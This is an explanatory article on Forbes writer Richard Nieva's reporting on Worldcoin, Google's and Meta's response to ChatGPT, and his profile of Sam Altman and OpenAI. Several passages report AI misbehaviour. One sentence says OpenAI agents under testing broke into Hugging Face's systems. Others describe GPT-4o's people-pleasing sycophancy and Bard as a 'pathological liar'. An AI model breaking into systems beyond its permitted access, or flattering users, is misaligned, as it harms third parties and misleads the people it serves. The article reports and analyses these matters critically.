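# Richard Nieva's Forbes reporting on Big Tech and generative AI

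## Who is Richard Nieva, and what has he covered at Forbes?

Richard Nieva is a senior writer at Forbes, the American business magazine, who covers artificial intelligence. Forbes hired him in June 2022, a few months before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Much of his work since then has covered the race that followed among Google, Meta, OpenAI and other firms to build and sell generative AI, which produces text, images, video or code in response to a request.

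This account of his Forbes articles is second-hand, based mostly on the short Bluesky posts in which Nieva announced his stories between August 2025 and April 2026, and on other outlets' reporting. The posts are good evidence of what he published, when he published it, and which figure he thought worth leading with, but poor evidence of how he arrived at that figure or what his subjects said in reply. The record for earlier years is thinner. Prowly's *Richard Nieva*, an entry in a media database, lists about twenty Forbes headlines from late 2024 and early 2025 without dates or bylines, so he may have written some of them with colleagues.

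### ChatGPT and the race that followed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview". It ran on a large language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model with only that training continues a text, and making it hold a conversation takes further work. OpenAI (2022) described this work in its launch announcement. Human trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the company trained a model from its GPT-3.5 series to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several answers to the same message. OpenAI used those rankings to build a second model that scores answers, and it used the scores to adjust the chatbot over several rounds.

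OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers. It thought this would be hard to fix because the scoring stage had no source of truth to check answers against, and training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. OpenAI released ChatGPT under a policy it calls iterative deployment, releasing AI in stages so that society can adapt and the company can correct problems found in use.

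OpenAI employees seem to have expected little of ChatGPT. According to an account quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, some of them bet on how many people would try it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president said one million people had tried it within five days. A press report two months after the launch put the number of users at more than 30 million. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, Willison trusted that number more than the 100 million then circulating, which came from a firm that estimates web traffic partly from browser extensions. He also highlighted the report's claim that OpenAI had released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies. If that is right, the rivalry began before the release.

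The launch put Google under pressure. Goldman (2025) recounts in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design underneath every modern large language model, and that most people in the field regarded Google as the leader in AI research. But chatbots threatened its search business by answering questions directly, and Google declared a "code red". Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, and on February 6 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, as Fortune (2023) reported. The advantage has shifted since then, and in December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red over Google's Gemini 3.

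### From Fortune to Forbes

Nieva, who comes from the East Bay, near San Francisco, had been writing about technology for about a decade when ChatGPT appeared. His Fortune author page lists pieces from December 2011 to September 2013, on subjects including cloud storage, the networking startup Nicira and a debate over Silicon Valley stock listings. The latest piece listed is an oral history of the file-sharing service Napster. He also worked at PandoDaily, a technology news site.

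Nieva became a senior reporter at CNET, where his beat ran "from Google and Facebook to smartphone theft", according to Worth's *Richard Nieva*, a short biography from those years. His best-known scoop there was about Eric Schmidt, who became Google's chief executive in 2001. CNET reported, citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter, that Schmidt had given up his last role at the company, as a technical adviser, after 19 years. CBS News carried the story as *Eric Schmidt, Who Led Google to Dominance, Has Left Company*.

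Nieva moved to BuzzFeed News, where John Paczkowski edited the technology and business coverage. Roush (2022), in *Forbes hires Paczkowski from BuzzFeed News*, reported in May 2022 that Paczkowski would take charge of Forbes's technology desk. Four of his BuzzFeed staff followed within weeks, including Nieva and Emily Baker-White, who had just revealed the contents of 80 internal TikTok meetings. Roush (2022), in *Forbes hires four BuzzFeed tech news staffers*, printed the memo in which Randall Lane, Forbes's chief content officer, welcomed them. Lane credited Nieva with the Schmidt story and called him a beat reporter who chases "both larger investigations and quick scoops". The memo is not a neutral source, but that description fits Nieva's work.

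### The Worldcoin investigation

In April 2022, Nieva and a colleague published an investigation at BuzzFeed News into Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency company that Altman had helped to found. Worldcoin proposed to give digital money to every person on Earth. To keep anyone from collecting twice, it sent out workers to scan people's irises with a chrome ball called the Orb. The founders said their goal was to lift billions of people out of poverty through a universal basic income. A second purpose was to let people prove online that they were human, which Fortune (2023) later presented as an answer to a problem that Altman's OpenAI had made tangible.

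The reporters had confidential presentations, the contracts of the "Orb operators" who did the scanning, and more than 100 screenshots of discussions between operators and executives. They also interviewed eight current and former operators. BuzzFeed News reported that Worldcoin had stored almost half a million iris scans, focusing on low-income countries in Africa and Asia, and that the currency it offered in return did not yet exist. People who signed up got a voucher, at first for $20 worth of tokens and later for 25 tokens. The voucher was worth nothing until the launch, which the company kept postponing. Users sent hundreds of angry messages to the operators, the only people from Worldcoin they had met.

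Much of the trouble came from how the company paid its operators. They normally earned $3 for each sign-up and $6 for each one above their target. Operators who fell short of 500 sign-ups two weeks in a row had to give up their Orb, and those who passed 700 two weeks in a row could get another. This rewarded volume, and two operators said people could cheat by signing up the same person more than once, which the Orb was meant to prevent. One described scanning about 20 friends repeatedly in one night. In March 2022 Worldcoin changed the terms in some markets, paying operators $5.30 if a new user came back to claim tokens at least three times and $0.60 otherwise. Some operators called a strike for April 1.

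One internal presentation described the technology as "a new kind of CAPTCHA for Web3", a test for telling people from bots on blockchain-based services. The reporters concluded that the real value of the field test lay in the Orb, not the giveaway. Alex Blania, Worldcoin's chief executive, said this was "just very wrong" and that the company had built a biometric device only because it had found no other solution. Worldcoin said it would delete the iris images once its algorithms were good enough, but gave no date.

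The more secure findings don't depend on the anonymous operators, who were in a pay dispute and had reason to be angry. Blania confirmed that repeat sign-ups had happened and that police had detained operators, in fewer than five incidents by his count. Kenya's data commissioner told the reporters that her office had not known Worldcoin was collecting Kenyans' biometric data and sending it abroad. The consent forms were in English, though the company said operators explained them in local languages. The claim about motive is less secure because it is inferred from internal documents. The inference is reasonable, but a company can want both a widely held currency and a working identity check, and Blania said Worldcoin mainly planned to make money from the currency's rise in value. The article disclosed that Andreessen Horowitz, one of Worldcoin's backers, had also invested in BuzzFeed.

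Worldcoin called this report and a similar one in MIT Technology Review unfair. Kenya later suspended the project, and The Conversation reported that several other countries were investigating it.

### His AI coverage at Forbes, by type

At Forbes, by contrast, most of the stories Nieva announced in 2025 and 2026 are about companies, and many focus on a valuation or revenue figure. The table lists the main ones by type, with publication dates, along with two earlier pieces on chipmakers.

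| Type | Date | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Executive interviews | October 9, 2025 | AMD's senior vice president of AI, on the chipmaker's deal with OpenAI |
| | November 28, 2025 | Mike Krieger of Anthropic, on selling to businesses |
| | February 4, 2026 | Further material from two interviews with Altman (with Anna Tong) |
| | April 9, 2026 | Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon's cloud business |
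| Magazine profiles | 2023 | Lisa Su, chief executive of AMD (cover story, with Iain Martin) |
| | September 3, 2025 | Mercor, which recruits people to train AI |
| | November 5, 2025 | Sierra, which makes AI agents for customer service |
| | February 3, 2026 | Sam Altman (cover story, with Anna Tong) |
| Funding and finance | 2024 | Nvidia's investments in startups |
| | September 30, 2025 | Grafana Labs, a data-monitoring firm with $400 million in annual recurring revenue |
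| | October 30, 2025 | Mercor's new funding round |
| | November 14, 2025 | Lovable, in talks to raise money at a $6 billion valuation (with Iain Martin and Rashi Shrivastava) |
| | March 11, 2026 | Replit, which raised $400 million at a $9 billion valuation |
| | March 17, 2026 | Vercel, a web-hosting company with revenue running at $340 million a year |
| Users | August 20, 2025 | Social workers, for whom Anthropic and the startup Binti offer help with paperwork |
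| | October 18, 2025 | Lonely older people who talk to AI bots (with Rashi Shrivastava) |
| | December 19, 2025 | ChatGPT users upset by the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 |

Lovable and Replit both sell "vibe coding", in which people make software by describing what they want to an AI. Prowly's list of Nieva's headlines from the previous winter includes stories about two other coding startups, Cognition and Codeium, valued at $2 billion and $1.25 billion. It also includes stories about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, Elon Musk's $97.4 billion bid for control of OpenAI, and data suggesting that AI search engines were not sending publishers the readers they had promised.

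### The firms around the laboratories

Much of this work covers companies that sell to the big AI laboratories or buy from them. The laboratories train and run their models on specialized processors, a market Nvidia dominates. In his first Forbes cover story, a 2023 profile of Lisa Su, Nieva wrote that she had rescued AMD, Nvidia's rival, and now wanted Nvidia's lead in AI chips. In 2024 he covered Nvidia's own investments in startups, which matter for competition because a chipmaker that funds AI startups is often funding its customers. When DeepSeek announced a model that it said had been cheap to build, one headline in Prowly's list described smaller chip startups as "rejoicing" at an opening against Nvidia.

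By October 2025, AMD had what Nieva called a "massive" deal with OpenAI. He interviewed AMD's senior vice president of AI, who said the company's work on software had helped win the deal. This is an AMD executive's explanation of AMD's success, so it deserves some caution, but it is plausible because a lab that changes chips also has to make its programs run on them. An order from OpenAI is better evidence of a challenge to Nvidia than Su's ambitions were two years earlier.

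OpenAI is also the important customer in the Amazon story. In April 2026, Garman told Nieva he hoped Amazon's deal with OpenAI would improve Trainium, the AI chip Amazon designs. He also said the company was "bullish" on the Middle East, although drone strikes had recently damaged data centers there.

The laboratories also pay people to write and correct the examples their models learn from, much as OpenAI's trainers did for ChatGPT, and the tasks get harder as the models improve. One headline in Prowly's list described fixing AI's wrong answers as a growing side job for American college graduates, and named the data company Scale as an employer newly focused on workers in the United States. Nieva's September 2025 profile of Mercor picks up the story just after Meta made a deal with Scale. The deal gave laboratories that compete with Meta a reason to take their work elsewhere, and a Mercor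 cofounder told Nieva that it is rare for "your biggest competitor" to get "torpedoed overnight". Eight weeks later, Nieva reported that new funding valued Mercor at $10 billion. Its founders, at 22, had become the world's youngest self-made billionaires, a year younger than Mark Zuckerberg was when he became one.

Nieva's November 2025 interview with Krieger focused on Anthropic's own figure that 60% of its business customers used more than one Claude product. Krieger offered this as a sign that usage is "sticky", meaning that customers tend to stay. Using several products may make it harder for a firm to leave, but only renewal rates would show whether it stays. The same month, Nieva profiled Sierra, a company valued at $10 billion that wants AI agents to become the main way businesses deal with their customers. Its founders, Bret Taylor and Clay Bavor, had worked for Zuckerberg and for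 Google's Sundar Pichai, and Nieva interviewed both former bosses.

The collected copy of Nieva's feed ends on April 23, 2026, with a story about Google's food waste, so it would not include any later posts. In March, he announced that he was taking over Forbes's Next Billion-Dollar Startups list, which covers companies valued at under $1 billion. Forbes published the new list on July 28. According to MarketScale, nearly every company on it uses AI in some form, in fields ranging from bone marrow research to power grids. MarketScale's account does not mention Nieva, so the evidence for his role in the list is his own March announcement.

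## How did he report Google's and Meta's response to ChatGPT?

Nieva was covering Google's reaction to ChatGPT by early February 2023. On February 1, he and Alex Konrad reported that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had just requested access to the company's code for the first time in years. Five days later, Nieva covered the announcement of Bard. The same month, Forbes published a longer explanation, "'AI First' To Last: How Google Fell Behind In The AI Boom". The title refers to chief executive Sundar Pichai's 2016 promise that Google would be "AI-first". Nieva's byline on this article is unconfirmed, so it is safer to attribute it to Forbes than to him.

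### Forbes's explanation

Forbes argued, roughly, that a run of public controversies had made Google wary of releasing AI. The first involved Duplex, a voice assistant that Pichai demonstrated in 2018. Duplex phoned a hair salon and booked an appointment, adding "um" and "uh" as a person might. The demonstration impressed people, but critics soon asked whether Duplex would tell the people it called that they were talking to a machine.

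The same year, Google employees protested Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI. More than 4,000 signed a petition against it and several resigned, according to the case summary in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026). Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles. The principles ruled out designing AI for weapons and committed the company to avoiding unfair bias and testing its systems for safety.

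Google then faced a dispute over language models themselves. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, wrote a paper with outside researchers arguing that these models string words together by probability without understanding them, and absorb the prejudices in their training text. Senior managers told her to retract it or remove the Google employees' names. MacKenzie (2025) recounts in *The Future of Search* that she lost her job in December 2020, though Google denied firing her, and that nearly 2,700 employees signed a letter of protest. Her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, lost her job two months later.

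By July 2023, Google had also lost all eight researchers who wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the technology behind ChatGPT. Their startups were then worth about $4.1 billion together, according to a Bloomberg piece by the columnist Parmy Olson, carried by Advisor Perspectives (2023).

After this hesitation, Google launched Bard in a hurry. It announced the chatbot the day before Microsoft was due to show a version of Bing built on OpenAI's technology. In Google's demonstration, Bard falsely claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about 8% of its market value, or about $100 billion. On an internal forum, employees called the launch "rushed" and "botched", according to a CNBC report summarized in Thurrott's *Report Details Google's Embarrassment Over AI Flub*. One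 of them noted that laying off 12,000 people had raised the share price by 3% and a single AI presentation had cut it by 8%. Fortune (2023) reported that in March, executives told staff that Bard was not a search product but conceded that they could not stop people from using it like one.

This explanation is weakest in linking the controversies to the delay. Duplex raised a question about deception and Maven raised one about weapons, but neither controversy shows that anyone at Google rejected a chatbot.

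### Why Google held its chatbot back

The Wall Street Journal published that evidence in March 2023, in a report by Miles Kruppa and Sam Schechner that Fox Business ran as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. The report describes the history of Meena, a chatbot that Google engineer Daniel De Freitas started as a side project around 2018. By 2020 his team wanted to release it at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with an earlier model. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on Meena until that year, said Google's leaders refused because it did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness.

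Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, joined the project. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. Shazeer and De Freitas asked Google to let outside researchers use it, to build it into the Google Assistant and later to offer a public demo. The Assistant team ran some experiments, but Google didn't offer a public demo. At Google's 2021 conference, Pichai showed two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper airplane. Pichai personally asked the two researchers to stay, without promising a release, but they left late that year to found a chatbot company, Character. Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022. According to Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google later fired, the company dropped the idea after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused an internal row.

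Safety was only part of the reason, even on this account. Current and former employees said executives also feared for Google's reputation and for search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's revenue of nearly $283 billion. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 24 hours because users taught it to post racist messages, and MacKenzie thinks Google's executives did not want to repeat that.

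Bloomberg's April 2023 report, reprinted in Insurance Journal as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), seems at first to describe a different company. Bloomberg drew on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. One employee who tested Bard before its release called it "a pathological liar". Another said it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. In February, nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it. People familiar with the matter said that in March, Google's AI governance lead, Jen Gennai, overruled a risk evaluation by members of her own team, who had found that Bard was not ready. Shortly afterwards, Google opened Bard to the public as an "experiment".

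Gennai said she did not make the decision alone. She said she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with more safeguards and disclaimers. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority, and some employees thought Bard was safer than its competitors.

Both reports can be true because they describe different periods. The refusals in the Journal's report run from about 2020 to 2022, and most of Bloomberg's complaints date from after the "code red" of December 2022. Nemade appears in both, describing the refusal of Meena in one and welcoming "some positive changes" from the code red in the other. Google had denied Meena even a limited release because it fell short on safety and fairness (Google's term for reducing bias). In December 2022 Gennai told her group that a product might need to reach only "80, 85 percent,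 or something" on fairness to launch, though child safety still required 100%. Google had lowered its standard for fairness, but nobody outside the company can say by how much because there is no published score for Meena.

This suggests that Google's caution depended heavily on having no serious competitor, since ChatGPT's success did nothing to make Bard's answers more accurate. Google could reply that millions of people had used an unreliable chatbot without a disaster, and that a second one adds less danger than the first. That is a fair argument for reconsidering its caution, but a poor one for overruling reviewers who had tested Bard itself.

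Olson's 2023 column is harder to reconcile with this account. She argued that slowness "doesn't always mean cautious" and blamed inertia. Former scientists told her that ideas had to pass through several layers of management, and one of the transformer's inventors said Google would not pursue anything smaller than a billion-dollar business. Google had about 7,100 people working on AI, by one estimate, while OpenAI had roughly 150 researchers. Her best evidence is that Google was slow to use the transformer even in its translation service, which had no chatbot that could embarrass the company. Bloomberg also found that ethics reviews of most products were voluntary, which makes it hard to see the reviewers as the main cause of the delay.

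But inertia doesn't explain why managers repeatedly refused a team that was asking to launch. I think the record shows that Google was generally slow to turn research into products and also had particular reasons to stop this one.

 Danny Goodwin, in Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*, called the result "a slow rush".

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) makes the boldest claim about the effect of Google's delay, that the industry would now be "unrecognisable" if the company had released LaMDA in mid-2021. This assumes LaMDA was ready, but Google's spokesman said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product that people could safely use every day. Tools built on LaMDA sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. The public forgave ChatGPT for making things up too, but it might have been less forgiving of a company with Google's reputation.

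### How "fell behind" has aged

Forbes's headline was a fair description of the products on sale in February 2023. It also held up for almost three years, while analysts kept describing Google as behind. In November 2025, Google released Gemini 3, which rose to the top of closely watched leaderboards. Bergen and Purnell (2025) reported in *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now 'fully awake'* that Alphabet had gained nearly $1 trillion in market value since mid-October. In 2023, Google had put Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, in charge of its AI work and focused that work on models that could compete with OpenAI's. Unlike OpenAI, Google also had large profits, data from search and YouTube, and its own AI chips, of which Anthropic had agreed to use up to a million. The public was slower to switch to Gemini, whose app had 73 million downloads in October 2025, compared with ChatGPT's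 93 million.

The lead did not last. Gemini 3.1 Pro topped an independent index of model performance in February 2026, four points ahead of Anthropic's best model, as Dias (2026) notes in *Nothing is on Fire at Google*. In May, Google promised a successor, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June, but never released it. In July, Bloomberg reported that the model's coding had fallen short of Google's goals, and Pichai named coding as an area to improve and told investors that Google needed Gemini 4 to compete at the frontier, according to Southern (2026) in *Pichai Says Google Needs Gemini 4 To Compete At The Frontier*. By August, Marcus (2026) was describing the company in *Google's biggest mistake?* as "widely viewed as having fallen behind", close to the words Forbes had used.

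Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, at first only to a group of cybersecurity partners. It said the model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, called this a potentially "massive catch-up", but cited a Bloomberg report that some employees had found the model lacking in internal tests. Google called the report inaccurate.

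Olson, again in Advisor Perspectives, blamed the 2026 lag on red tape. She wrote that Google had launched several overlapping coding tools because its managers win promotion by launching products, not maintaining them, and that its researchers had to compete with cloud customers for computing power. These explanations have little to do with fear of releasing a chatbot. They fit her 2023 explanation better than Forbes's, although she is the same columnist making the same case again. Shazeer, who had since returned to Google, left again, this time for OpenAI.

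### The researchers at Meta and DeepMind

Nieva also interviewed scientists whose labs had to adjust to the race. In late 2023, as Meta's AI lab FAIR turned ten, he spoke to its founding director, Yann LeCun, and Joelle Pineau, another of its leaders. FAIR had traditionally published its research, and Meta had just extended that openness to a commercial product by letting outsiders download its language model Llama 2. LeCun later said Meta's leaders had debated the decision every week, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

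In a separate interview with TIME in January 2024, LeCun defended open source and called the idea that AI could threaten humanity's existence "preposterous". He has long doubted that the technology behind ChatGPT leads to human-level AI. He argues that language models only predict text and so do not understand the world. His alternative is the "world model", which learns how things behave from video and other physical data so that it can predict the effects of an action. He has said such systems may take about a decade to mature.

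That put him at odds with Meta, which increasingly responded to ChatGPT by building and shipping language models. After Llama 4 disappointed in 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new AI division. LeCun, who had reported to Meta's chief product officer, now reported to Wang. *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* (Smith, 2025) recounts that former employees told Fortune FAIR was "dying a slow death". Meta cut about 600 AI jobs that October.

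Pineau, who had led FAIR's work on world models, left in 2025. LeCun's plan to leave became public in November. According to French Tech Journal, he later said he left because Meta had drawn FAIR into the short-term goals of its language-model teams and because there was talk of restricting what researchers could publish. He said he remained on good terms with Mark Zuckerberg, who had backed the world-model research. LeCun is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a startup that Fortune (2025) described as building systems that observe and interact with the physical world. His departure is evidence of a disagreement about research, but it doesn't show who was right about language models.

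In 2024, Nieva interviewed John Jumper, who worked on a different use of AI. At Google DeepMind, Jumper led the work on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and he shared that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Such research brought Google prestige but, as Bergen and Purnell noted, little profit. After the 2023 reorganization, DeepMind focused almost entirely on models that could keep pace with its rivals.

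Google also became less open. In 2017 it had let its researchers publish the transformer, which OpenAI then used to build ChatGPT. Olson reported in Advisor Perspectives that by mid-2026 Google was making its AI scientists wait six months before publishing, to see whether their work could be useful to Gemini. Jumper left for Anthropic that year.

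## What did his reporting on Sam Altman and OpenAI show?

Forbes published Nieva and Anna Tong's cover profile of Sam Altman on February 3, 2026. Nieva wrote that they had interviewed Altman twice. They also talked to Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, Bob Iger of Disney, Brian Chesky of Airbnb and Paul Graham, who co-founded the startup accelerator Y Combinator. Several of them have backed Altman or done business with him, but they didn't only praise him.

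In his post announcing the profile, Nieva called one of Graham's remarks about Altman "resonant": "He's good at getting people to do what he wants." Graham was explaining why he had handed Y Combinator to Altman in 2014, according to *Sam Altman Expects to Get What He Wants*, Gizmodo's critical article about the profile. Altman later surprised the accelerator's team by becoming chief executive of OpenAI's for-profit arm, and they asked him to step down. According to Gizmodo's summary of the profile, Altman also insisted on releasing ChatGPT in 2022 while the rest of OpenAI's board worried that it was too early. If that is right, the launch was more contested than the label "research preview" suggests.

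### The claim to have built AGI

Altman told the reporters, "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a disputed term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Nadella, whose company is one of OpenAI's main investors, told Forbes, "I don't think we are anywhere close." He described reaching AGI as a technical process and said it was "not about Sam or me declaring it."

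A few days after making the claim, Altman withdrew most of it, saying he had meant it "as a spiritual statement, not a literal one". He said AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though probably not a big one. These remarks appear in techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026), a copy of a short item from The Verge. Nothing in the coverage suggests that Nadella's remark prompted the withdrawal.

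OpenAI's models can't have changed much in those few days, so Altman was reinterpreting his statement rather than correcting it in light of new evidence. He could do that because he had never said what test an AI would have to pass to count as AGI. "Very close" is also hard to disprove. His later remark about breakthroughs was more informative, because it meant that OpenAI still needed many of them and had not yet built AGI.

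Altman's other statements don't settle the matter. In January 2025 he dismissed rumors that OpenAI had achieved AGI, writing "nor have we built it", Fortune (2025) reported. On another occasion he said that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and that the industry had never defined it, according to Windows Central. He suggested moving on to superintelligence, which he defined as a system that could do a better job than any person, even one using AI, as US president, head of a major company or director of a very large laboratory. By July 2026 he thought the singularity had arrived, according to the headline of Fortune's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026). In September he predicted that OpenAI's next model would invent things that matter, calling that "a very AGI-like thing".

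A claim like the one in the profile is therefore better evidence of Altman's confidence than of what OpenAI's models could do. He also had a reason to sound confident, since he was seeking money from Nvidia and Amazon at the time. Nadella wasn't neutral either, since he had described Microsoft and OpenAI as "frenemies", but his point about declarations holds regardless. The profile was much more useful for printing the retreat along with the claim.

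### A plan to hand OpenAI to an AI

Altman also told Forbes that he planned to eventually hand the company over to an AI model. He argued that if OpenAI's goal is to build AI that can run companies, it should be willing to go first. "I would never stand in the way of that," he said (quoted in Agarwal, 2026, *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI*).

Other outlets treated this as news, but Altman had said much the same on stage in October 2025. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he told the economist Tyler Cowen "shame on me" if OpenAI did not become the first big company with an AI chief executive. Altman said he meant "the whole thing", not only parts of the company as Cowen had assumed.

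Altman was more specific with Cowen about how this might work, and his account made it sound more like a planning exercise than a succession plan. In a thought experiment, he asks what would have to happen for an AI to run OpenAI much better than he does, and what stands in the way. He said this helped him decide how to organize the company. He expected AI to do most of the work of running one sizable division within a "small single-digit number of years". He thought AI might make good decisions "pretty soon", but that people could take much longer to trust it, and he raised the possibility of staying on as the company's public face.

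Nieva said Altman "seemed dead serious" about this, but "that could also be hubris". He was discussing the profile with Giacomo Tognini, a deputy editor at Forbes, in a video dated February 13. The quotations come from Stellar Moments' *Is OpenAI Moving Too Fast?* (2026), a machine-written summary of the video, so they are less reliable than quotations from a transcript. That month Altman also told a summit in New Delhi that a superintelligence would eventually be a better chief executive than any human, "certainly me". He thought early versions of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, according to Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman says not even the CEO’s job is safe from AI*.

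The plan is hard to reconcile with the AGI claim. If AGI means AI that can run a company, and OpenAI had "basically" built it, Altman could have started handing over in February. The plan also seems to conflict with his statement at a G20 meeting in September, reported by Axios, that "people should run the future, not AI". The two could be compatible if a human board appointed the AI, set its goals and could dismiss it. But the board would then have to judge the decisions of a system it had chosen for being better at the job than any person.

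### Too many projects

The Rundown, an AI newsletter, called the profile a "masterclass" in how Altman generates headlines, but wondered whether OpenAI could keep up with his visions. Gizmodo was harsher, portraying him as a man used to getting his way who had no clear idea what came next. Improve the News' *Altman Says AI Could Eventually Replace Him as OpenAI CEO* (2026) presented an admiring view, that the succession plan showed he cared more about the technology than about his own position, and a skeptical one, that he was a distracted executive whose declarations went beyond his results.

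The skeptics' best evidence came from the profile, which reported that OpenAI employees privately worried about doing "too much too quickly". Some also thought the company had missed easy opportunities, such as helping Apple upgrade its Siri assistant. Apple had chosen Google for that work despite already working with OpenAI.

In the video, Nieva repeated the employees' worry. Besides ChatGPT, OpenAI was working on the video generator Sora, a web browser, products for businesses and a device designed with Jony Ive, formerly of Apple. It had also committed $1.4 trillion to data centers. Nieva saw Altman's personal investments as another sign of poor focus. Gizmodo and Stellar Moments reported that Altman had invested in more than 400 companies, while The Rundown quoted Forbes as saying more than 500. Altman reportedly called the criticism "well-deserved".

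The device was one of the riskier projects. Altman had shown the reporters his collection of historical objects, which ranged from a stone hand axe to a chip that had trained an early version of ChatGPT. He told them the device might have watched where his eyes lingered in his office, worked out what interested him and suggested which objects to bring to the interview. Nieva cautioned that it is "really hard" to get consumers to use such devices. Altman had already backed one failure, a wearable AI pin from the startup Humane.

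The worry about focus has held up well. By August 2026, OpenAI had given up Sora and its browser to concentrate scarce computing power and staff on more general AI, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of Altman's interview with the podcaster David Senra. Nothing indicates that the profile influenced this decision, and Google's recovery with Gemini had already given OpenAI a strong reason to narrow its work.

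### Iterative deployment and its costs

Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI who was suing the company, had repeatedly accused it of weak safety practices. Altman told Forbes it was "crazy" how much time Musk spent attacking OpenAI and said of Musk's side, "Their own house is on fire on these things consistently." This doesn't answer Musk's criticism of OpenAI, though it may be a fair criticism of his own AI company, xAI. Agarwal noted that people had filed several lawsuits against OpenAI in late 2025, alleging that poor safeguards had contributed to mental health crises, suicides and violence.

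Altman's fuller answer on safety is iterative deployment, the policy under which OpenAI released ChatGPT. In CNBC's *Sam Altman* (June 2026), he said people were "right to be anxious" about AI and that society should have "antibodies against too rapid of change". He said OpenAI releases its technology in stages because "we want society to see the technology" and have a chance to object. In August, he told Senra that companies make AI safer more by deploying it, reporting incidents and fixing what goes wrong than by trying to predict its social effects in a laboratory. He cited ChatGPT's billion users as evidence that this works.

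In October Altman was blunter, saying "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. He opposed having companies severely restrict access to prevent every major hack and scam, because he thought people would do far more good than harm with AI. But *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he wanted the world to "accept bounded risks, accept risks that we understand", not catastrophic ones.

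This argument works well for harms that are small, quick to appear and easy to reverse. A laboratory can't predict everything that a billion people will do with a chatbot. But Altman's evidence is weaker with that many users, because a harm that strikes one in a million would still reach 1,000 people, and the next version of ChatGPT couldn't undo the harm if one of them died.

The objection is that OpenAI decides when to release a model while the public bears much of the harm from its mistakes. In the video, Nieva described the approach as seeing "how people react" instead of thinking about problems ahead of time. That overstates the case if he meant that OpenAI does no testing before a release, but outside critics have made similar complaints. In November 2025, Fortune ran an Associated Press story about an accusation that OpenAI showed a "consistent and dangerous pattern" of rushing products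 to market.

Nieva had also written with Rashi Shrivastava and Phoebe Liu about Altman's lack of a financial stake in OpenAI. In a video about that article, Forbes quoted a management professor who said it was "unclear" that pioneering leaders would be the ones to pay when things went wrong. She was talking about money, but the same question applies to safety.

Some of the people harmed have never used the product. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Releasing a model to the public in stages does not prevent this kind of harm, because it happened before any release. Altman told Axios in September that he expected progress on safety to set the pace from then on. That standard differs from the one he gave CNBC because it depends on whether OpenAI can control its models as well as on whether society has had time to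 adjust.

Accepting only "risks that we understand" also conflicts with iterative deployment, which is supposed to reveal risks that nobody has understood yet. A company can't be sure in advance that these risks will be bounded.

### The users who lost GPT-4o

In a December 2025 story about ChatGPT users, Nieva reported that OpenAI had wanted its new model, GPT-5, to be less warm and agreeable than GPT-4o. A group of users said the change was disruptive, particularly for people with autism, ADHD and special needs.

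There was a good reason to make the model less agreeable. The Decoder described GPT-4o's style as "complacent, people-pleasing", and a chatbot that tries to please people may also agree with someone who is wrong or unwell. But a style that is risky for one person may make the product usable for another. The story relies on users' own testimony, and people who organize against a change are likely to be those it upset most. Their accounts are good evidence that some people found the change hard, but not of how many did.

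OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after protests. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these subscribers had needed more time to adapt tasks such as "creative ideation" and preferred the model's warmth. The company announced on January 29 that it would permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, that newer models reflected feedback from GPT-4o's fans, and that users could now adjust ChatGPT's tone.

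The 0.1% usage figure is less decisive than it looks. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for subscribers, so if the figure covers everyone who uses ChatGPT, most of them could not have chosen the model. Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

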